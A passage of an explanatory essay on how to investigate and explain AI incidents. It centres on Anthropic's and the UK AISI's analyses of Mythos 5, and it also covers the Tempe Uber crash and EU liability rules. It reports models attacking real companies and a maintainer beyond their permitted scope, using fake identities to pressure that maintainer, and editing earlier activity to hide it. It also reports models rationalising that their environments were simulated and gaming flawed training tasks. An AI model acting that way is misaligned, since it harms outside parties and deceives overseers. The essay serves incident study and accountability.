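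Signs of rationalisation have a similar problem. Anthropic found them consistently in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. One description included the phrase "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the description may only summarise the text.

In practice, Anthropic trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than reruns and internal readings, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. That ranking is debatable in this case, since Anthropic's July mistake came from taking the chain of thought at face value.

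### The three related incidents

The other incidents happened in exercises built by the same partner. In each one, the prompt wrongly said there was no internet access and did not say which systems were in scope.

| Model | What happened | How the model described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours; it tried to get into neighbouring systems and entered one | Part of a sealed replica of the internet |
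| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, could not abort the task and broke into an outside system | Part of the exercise, but not a simulation |

The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet was real. It labelled 31 percent of the evidence as real, while a separate copy that saw the evidence piece by piece labelled 66 percent as real. When Anthropic repeated this deliberation, the model concluded 75 percent of the time that it was in a simulation. Unlike Mythos 5, it always admitted at least some bias when questioned.

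In the original run, the research model recognised a real company's name and stopped. This is weak evidence of a reliable safeguard, because the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of reruns from that point, each lasting up to ten actions. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

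Having no way to end the task also affected the model's behavior. When Anthropic reran the research model with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target had gone down. When the reruns started later, from its deliberation about the internet, it quit within ten turns 40 percent of the time.

Authorisation mattered more to Opus 4.7's behaviour than whether the company was real. The model said yes 89 percent of the time when asked whether the company was real, and 75 percent of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. It interacted with the company's system in about 69 percent of unmodified reruns and 67 percent of reruns with an added record showing that the business was years old. A banner forbidding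 access lowered this to about 23 percent, and in most of those cases the model only read from the system without changing anything. A direct note from the operator lowered it to zero.

The Opus 4.6 version tried to abort the task eight times. Anthropic has examined this incident in less depth, partly because it involved an early checkpoint of an older model. But the model never described the environment as simulated in its chain of thought, so believing the environment was simulated cannot explain all four incidents.

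### How unusual Mythos 5 was

To test more models, Anthropic built simulated security exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or publishing a malicious package, in 82 percent of runs. The figure was 31 percent for Opus 5, 33 percent for Mythos 5.1 and between 12 and 39 percent for the other five models.

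In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. In 24 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but reasoned that the people were bots or actors. The runs were in fact simulated, and an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, so the comparison between models is more informative than the rates themselves.

Anthropic's figures do not fully support its statement that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in all the replications. In tests involving ordinary coding work in a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, compared with 70 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the models carried out the simulated attack on Hugging Face, so Mythos 5 did no worse than the others in that test either.

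### The search for a training cause

Anthropic also scored its models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, in 12 simulated scenarios with five runs of each. Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The earlier Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, and the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. But most older models scored higher than Mythos 5, at about 4.5 to 5.9. One of them, Opus 4.7, did severe harm in only 22 percent of the security exercises. Average biased-reasoning scores therefore do not explain why Mythos 5 did severe harm so much more often in those exercises.

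Next, Anthropic used automatic classifiers to search the reinforcement learning attempts for cases in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then acted against it. Mild forms of this appeared in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's attempts early in training, 1.7 percent midway and 2.0 percent late. In 42 percent of the flagged attempts, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation, while in only 0.5 percent it argued that the situation was not real.

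The closest match to the incident came from tasks in which the model operated mock websites and applications. Some of these tasks were flawed and could not be solved as intended. In those tasks, the model guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts or invented data, and justified this by saying that the environment was simulated. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. About 0.025 percent of all of Mythos 5's training attempts contained such behaviour.

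The model was right about being in a simulation during these tasks. Anthropic suggests that training in many simulated environments may bias its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are uncertain. That assumption would have held in training but not in the new situation. This bias would explain the model's false belief that it was in a simulation, but not why it thought being in one made destructive actions acceptable.

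Anthropic infers that its training did not directly encourage biased reasoning, because the rates did not increase. That inference is reasonable but indirect, because the overall rate could have fallen even if some flawed tasks rewarded the behaviour, as long as other tasks discouraged it more strongly. Checking whether the flagged attempts scored above the average for their tasks would be a more direct test, but Anthropic gives no such figures.

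The mock-website tasks also correlate poorly with later behaviour. Within the relevant groups of tasks, the rate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.65 percent early in training to 0.14 percent late. Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21 percent, but one of the lowest scores for biased reasoning. This is evidence that the tasks alone didn't cause the behaviour, although they could have contributed in combination with something else.

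### What the branch comparison shows

Anthropic had also removed some training that might have helped. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the first included a few early *alignment environments*, tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left these environments out of the second version because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

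The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers the removal a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

Comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of the alignment environments, because the second also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. A model trained not to ask such questions might be less likely to check whether a public website is within the scope of its task.

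In a later, separate experiment, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained a new branch from it with a wider range of alignment environments. Anthropic then scored the checkpoint, the branch and the released model in the 12 scenarios.

| Model | Mean biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 |
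| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |

The score fell by 2.4 points in the new branch and by 1.1 points in the released model, so the new branch improved by 1.3 points more. Since both started from the same weights, this is good evidence that more alignment training can reduce biased reasoning in these scenarios.

This is much weaker evidence about what caused the biased reasoning. The score was already 5.2 before the branches separated, so the cause lay in earlier training. A remedy can also work without reversing the original cause. For example, training on a small amount of secure code repaired the model that insecure code had misaligned, even though a lack of secure code hadn't caused the misalignment.

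The comparison also does not show that the new branch would have avoided publishing the package to PyPI. The score measures how the model reasons in simulated scenarios, and Anthropic does not report how often the branch publishes the package when rerun from the incident record. The 60 runs for each model cover only 12 scenarios, and there was only one branch of each kind. Repeating each branch with several seeds and counting harmful actions would test the explanation more directly.

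### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 was also involved in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise by seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

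In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. But these runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions, accounts and files that later agents found and used.

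Anthropic noted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that internet access was deliberate in this case, whereas the package incident resulted from a misconfiguration. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid using their internet access in this way. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the task did not have to seem impossible for this to happen.

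Anthropic had said that in its own four incidents, no model tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. At AISI, however, one agent offered to collaborate with others, and after someone challenged the agent behind the malicious change, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The package incident alone therefore gives too narrow a picture of what Mythos 5 might do.

After the incident, AISI began checking old evaluations for similar behaviour. It had scanned around 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

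### The October analyses

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of this incident on October 23. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments. The researchers started from the point just before the model submitted the malicious change and edited the summary of its earlier work to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 simulated turns or asked it about the situation.

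After about four edits, Mythos 5 wrote in most samples that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples (12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 31 percent).

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one explicit statement stopped the original plan to upload the package, but the position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while AISI put its edits in a summary, after which the model could take many more turns. Contradictions in the edited summary also came up in the model's reasoning, so it may have given the new information less weight. Putting the same sentence in each position would test whether position explains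 the difference.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly in part because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test.

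The researchers also listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file is not evidence for or against that conclusion.

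All the invalid arguments the investigators found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is consistent with biased reasoning, but we should expect some imbalance when the maintainer is real, because a model can support the true conclusion with sound arguments but needs bad ones to support the false one. Counting invalid arguments in a matched case with a simulated maintainer would be a fairer test.

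Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic's own October analysis reran the incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of reruns, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. These figures suggest a larger difference between models than AISI's do, but the starting points and conditions differed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. If Anthropic meant its newer live monitors, the claim is consistent with the September finding that a monitor reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the package incident.

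AISI did not identify a training cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but say testing this would require details of how Anthropic trained the model.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has published the full transcript of the package incident, so anyone can check the company's quotations and the order of events. AISI's experiments provide outside support for the finding that Mythos 5 uses poor arguments to justify attacks. But the two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their October analyses were not fully independent. Few others can repeat the reruns because, as iTnews points out, Anthropic offers the model only by invitation.

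Anthropic is the only source for the training explanation, including the rates of biased reasoning in training, the flawed tasks, the decision between the two versions and the scores of the branches. It is also the only source for the internal readings. Language models did much of the grading, and staff could not check every label by hand.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak with employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR transcripts and access to review AISI's own incident. In describing the agreement, Anthropic does not specifically mention training data or intermediate checkpoints, which METR would need to test the training explanation itself.

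## Stating the cause and judging the explanation

An investigation often ends with several findings that each look like the cause. After an agent deletes a company's backups, an investigator may find that nothing in the input identified the files as the only copies, that the model represented them as test copies, and that its training had rewarded careless deletion. A manager may also have switched off the software's approval step. All of these can be true at once. In a good explanation, the investigator states which question each finding answers and how confident they are in it.

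### Five levels of cause

| Level | Finding in the backup case | How to test it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering situation | Nothing in the input said that these were the only copies | Add that fact and rerun | Have the backup tool display it |
| Internal representation | The model represented the files as test copies | Remove the representation just before the deletion | Train the model to check before it deletes |
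| Training examples | Attempts that deleted files without permission earned full marks | Retrain without those attempts | Correct the scoring and retrain |
| Surrounding software | The agent could delete backups without approval | Read the settings; rerun with approval required | Require approval |
| The organisation's decisions | A manager had switched off the approval step | Read the change records; interview staff | Restrict who can switch off safeguards |

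Suppose the agent deletes the backups in 60 of 100 reruns of the original record. Separately, adding the fact that these are the only copies lowers this to 20, removing the representation lowers it to 25, and requiring approval lowers it to zero. The reductions of 40, 35 and 60 percentage points add up to 135, more than the original 60, because each change interrupts the same chain of events at a different point. An investigator therefore can't divide the incident into shares, such as 30 percent training and 70 percent software.

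The remedies also differ in what they protect. An approval step protects the backups whatever the agent's reasons, but it doesn't protect other files. Retraining could make the agent more careful with all files, but it may not work in situations the new training doesn't cover.

In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) argues that public debate confuses faulty information with faulty systems. In February 2026, a US missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people. A preliminary military investigation attributed the strike to a database error that had wrongly listed the school as a military facility for at least ten years. A person using the database would have made the same mistake, and more testing of an AI system would not have corrected the entry. Santoro therefore holds the people who maintained and verified the data responsible.

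Santoro's other main example is less clear. A model for predicting sepsis missed about two-thirds of cases at an American hospital, and he attributes this to incomplete patient records. But a poor model could miss as many even with complete records. To find out which was the cause, researchers would have to complete the records and see whether the model then detected the missed cases. The records and the model can also both be at fault, as when a system accepts a ten-year-old entry without checking its date.

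### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the software, the operator, the company and the regulators. The table is based on the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

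| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
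| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software detected her from about 350 feet away but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. If a person is 2.8 metres from the car's path and has been moving towards it at 1.4 metres per second, the software can use the earlier positions to predict that the person will reach the path in two seconds, but without those positions it treats the person as standing still. When the classification briefly stayed the same, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

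Under another rule, the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The NTSB's account of the crosswalk's role is inconsistent. In one passage, it says the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says the crosswalk affected only the goal the software assigned, and that the software could identify pedestrians. The second account fits the described design better, because the software assigned goals after classifying an object. The missing goal helps explain why a correct classification might not have been enough, but it doesn't explain why the classification was wrong.

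### The braking rules

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. Avoiding the collision required harder braking than the software allowed, so it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres, and it expected the operator to take over in a real emergency. After the delay, the software was designed to brake at the maximum it allowed only if that could prevent the collision completely. Maximum braking could not do that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

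The car was moving at about 19.3 metres per second and had about 22 metres left. To stop in that distance, it needed to decelerate at 19.3² ÷ (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 metres per second squared. Its brakes could manage about 9.0 on that road, but the software limited deceleration to 7. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed.

If the car had started braking at once within both limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20, which would have lowered the impact speed to about 24 mph. Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have made little difference, although it looks like the most obvious fault.

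### Which parts were learned

Ranney, an Uber engineer, said in the talk *Inside a Self-driving Uber* that the company's perception software, which detects and classifies objects, consisted mostly of learned models. The software that predicted where objects would go combined learned models with hand-written rules, and the planning software enforced traffic laws. The talk describes Uber's system in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the version in the crash.

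The changing classifications probably came from learned models, but people chose the rules that discarded earlier positions, assigned goals and limited braking. A more reliable classifier might have prevented the crash, but so might a rule that kept the earlier positions when the classification changed. The case is therefore a poor example of a harmful action caused only by training.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions, to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. In the company's simulation, a later version of the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. That version included several changes, so the simulation doesn't show which ones were necessary.

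The explanation of what the classifier learned remains incomplete. The training data may have contained too few people pushing bicycles across dark roads, but the NTSB's account of the classifications doesn't establish this. Testing it would require the training images and, ideally, a retrained classifier.

### The operator, the company and the probable cause

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react.

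Uber had trained its operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the software did not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian's likely goal. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators in each car to one. The company rarely checked the recordings from the cameras that faced the operators.

Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking, partly because their radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided some outside support by repeating the situation with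 a crash dummy on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and failure to prevent them from relying too much on automation. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

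The NTSB discussed the classification errors and the braking rules in its separate findings, where it criticised Uber for failing to manage the software's limitations, but left them out of the probable cause statement. It reasoned that developers should expect an experimental system to fail, so safety depended on the other safeguards. This omission suits the agency's task of preventing accidents, but a reader who saw only the probable cause would learn almost nothing about why the car misjudged the woman's path. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages over the accident.

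### "Believed", "knew" and "intended"

People might naturally say that the car believed the woman was a bicycle. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended such language in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), arguing that we can treat a system as having beliefs and aims when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. Murray Shanahan urges more caution in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). A language model generates likely continuations of text, and words such as "knows" and "believes" can lead people to assume it has human abilities that it lacks. He accepts these words as shorthand when people understand how the system works.

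The choice of words affects who or what seems responsible. "It believed the server was simulated" suggests an honest mistake, while "it knew the server was real" suggests indifference to harm. The Mythos 5 investigation showed that a model's own account of its beliefs is not enough evidence, so an investigator should have other evidence before writing "believed" or "knew".

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
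|---|---|
| The system represented the files as test copies | A probe reads this from the activations and also works on matched cases without shortcuts |
| It believed they were test copies | Changing the representation or the evidence changes several kinds of action in the expected way, and its answers agree when the wording of the question changes |
| It knew they were the only copies | The evidence for belief is present, the belief was true, and the system had good grounds for it before acting |
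| It intended to destroy the data | It looks for other ways to destroy the data when one fails, and continues when destruction serves no other purpose |

Intention must be judged carefully because an agent can foresee a harm without aiming for it. Suppose an agent deletes backups to free disk space. If it leaves the backups alone when it has enough space elsewhere, destroying the data was probably not its final aim. But it may still have represented the loss correctly and chosen deletion as a means, so this result doesn't show that it acted by mistake. To help distinguish these possibilities, investigators could test the agent with a harmless way to free space, with a clear warning about the loss, and with both.

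In the Tempe crash, "the software classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would follow the lane" is more precise than "the car believed she was a bicycle". The classification changed within fractions of a second, and nothing suggests a stable belief that guided many different actions. The word "knew" is easier to support for Uber as an organisation, because its operator training shows the company was aware that people crossed the road outside crosswalks.

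Dennett's and Shanahan's readers can agree that adding a fact lowered the number of deletions, even if they never agree on whether a language model really has beliefs. An investigator can therefore report the test result first and use words like "believed" only to summarize it.

### The dispute over explanations made afterwards

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use models whose calculations people can follow, rather than rely on later explanations. Many explanation methods build a simpler model that imitates the original. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but one that matches it in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a person affected by a decision may not know which group their case is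 in. Rudin also argues that models people can follow are often just as accurate on structured data such as criminal records.

This is a strong argument where such a model exists, but nobody has built one that can do what a large language model does. The Tempe crash partly supports Rudin, because investigators could state exactly how the braking rules worked, while the classification errors remained unexplained. However, the rules were also readable before the crash, and that did not prevent it.

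Bordt, Finck and colleagues raise a different problem in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). The party providing an explanation may have interests opposed to those of the person receiving it. Explanation methods require choices, such as which case to use for comparison, and often no single choice is correct, so the provider can choose the explanation that suits it best.

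Suppose an agent deletes files only when the user's instruction is vague and the approval step is off. The vague instruction explains the deletion when compared with a case where the instruction is clear, and the missing approval step explains it when compared with a case where approval is required. The developer could publish only the first comparison and blame the user, while the user could publish only the second and blame the developer. Both would be telling the truth, and an outsider who saw one comparison could not tell that it had been chosen selectively.

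Investigators often depend on the companies they are investigating. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical director at Volvo as members of the group that examined the car's software. Uber supplied the data on how the software had classified the woman. The investigators examined a playback of the sensor data and compared the car's recorded movements with Volvo's separate records. These checks made it harder for either company to shape the account, but the Volvo records could not confirm how Uber's software had classified her.

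Causal testing is the best defence of later explanation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, while keeping other influences fixed, would change the second. An edited rerun applies this idea to the original model, so it doesn't need a simpler imitation. It also produces a prediction that can fail, such as "the agent will delete the backups less often if it learns that they are the only copies".

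Causal testing answers much of Rudin's objection for a specific claim about one incident, but it does not make the whole model understandable or show that it will be safe elsewhere. It answers the objection from Bordt and colleagues only if the opposing party can also run tests or at least help choose them, because a developer who alone chose and ran the tests could report the results selectively. Both sides can agree on the comparisons before seeing the results, publish every result, and have an independent expert repeat the most important tests.

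### The EU rules in December 2026

European Union law can require companies to keep or disclose evidence after an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that, under the AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically and their providers must keep the logs. Organisations that use such systems must tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents, and Article 73 requires the provider to report them.

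As adopted in 2024, Article 73 requires a report once the provider has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is generally due within 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, and sooner for deaths and some other serious cases. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

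A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An investigator in December 2026 therefore can't rely on these rules for logs or a report. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

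New compensation rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) start sooner, covering products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. A May 2026 correction set this date. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the earlier wording, "after 9 December 2026", which would have excluded products released on December 9 itself. Member states have until December 9 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

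The directive treats software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Only natural persons can receive compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage. If an agent deleted a company's backups, the company would have no claim under the directive, but a person who lost family photographs might.

A person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs or training records. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is millions of lines of logs.

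The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court can presume some of these:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is typical of it.
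- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they are trying to prove is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose an agent deletes a person's photographs when asked only to rename a document. If the court considers this an obvious malfunction, it presumes a defect, and it can presume the causal link because lost files are typical damage from such a defect. The claimant doesn't have to find the training examples behind the behaviour. But these presumptions only determine who has to prove what, so an investigator should not cite them as evidence of how the model works.

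Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a company's liability, but the injured person's own fault can. Releasing a better version later does not on its own make the old version defective. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Evidence that researchers already knew how to test for the behaviour would weaken that defence.

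### A model cause statement

Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest grading each claim by the investigator's access. In their example of the financial firm, they assign high confidence to the developer's finding, medium to the firm's and low to the regulator's. Access matters, but it is a poor basis for a grade by itself, because a customer's hundred controlled reruns can be better evidence than a developer's single influence score.

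A more useful scale is based on how well each claim was tested. In the statement below, *high* means a direct record or a repeated, controlled test supports the claim and chance is an unlikely explanation. *Medium* means the evidence is good but a specific alternative remains. *Low* means the evidence is only a correlation, or a difference that chance could explain. The case and figures are invented.

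The agent deleted the company's only backups while trying to free disk space. It could do so because the company had switched off the approval step. The lack of information about the backups made the deletion more likely. Earlier training may have contributed, but the evidence for this is weak.

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the backups | The command log and storage log agree | High |
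| Requiring approval would have blocked this command | The software blocked it in all 100 reruns with approval required | High |
| Missing information made deletion more likely | The agent deleted the files in 20 of 100 reruns that said they were the only copies, and in 50 of 100 that added a neutral fact | High |
| A representation of the files as test copies contributed | Removing it lowered deletions from 60 to 25 of 100; removing a random direction of equal size left 57; an overlapping feature could explain the drop | Medium |
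| Destroying data was not the agent's final aim | It left the backups alone in 96 of 100 reruns with enough free space elsewhere; it may still have accepted the loss as a means | Medium |
| Rewarded deletions in training contributed | A version retrained without them deleted the backups in 4 of 60 full runs, compared with 12 of 60; there was only one training of each kind | Low |
| A manager switched off approval to save time | The change record identifies the manager, but the reason comes from one interview | High for the act, medium for the reason |

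The investigators have not yet established whether the agent would delete other important files, or why it deleted the backups rather than larger files that it could have removed safely.

The company should restore the approval step now and have its backup tool identify data that has no other copy. The developer should repeat the retraining with several random seeds before presenting the rewarded deletions as an established cause.

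### A checklist for judging an explanation

1. **Does each claim say what it is comparing?** "The instruction caused the deletion" is incomplete until the reader knows what would have happened with a different instruction.
2. **Did the tests use the system from the incident?** Results from a newer model or a simplified simulation are weaker evidence about the original event.
3. **Are the counts and controls there?** A percentage without the number of runs, or an edit without a neutral comparison, may reflect chance or a reaction to any change.
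4. **Could the test have counted against the explanation?** The investigators should state what result would have changed their minds.
5. **Does independent evidence support personal accounts?** This applies to people as well as models, as the Tempe operator's statement about the tablet shows.
6. **Does the explanation treat a successful remedy as proof of the cause?** An approval step can stop a deletion without revealing why the agent attempted it.
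7. **Who chose the tests, and who could repeat them?** The reader should know about any conflict of interest and any result that the investigators left out.
8. **Is there evidence for "knew" or "intended"?** If there is only a label from a probe or a sentence in the chain of thought, the word is too strong.
9. **Which step remains unexplained?** In the Tempe crash, it was the learned software's failure to recognise a pedestrian.
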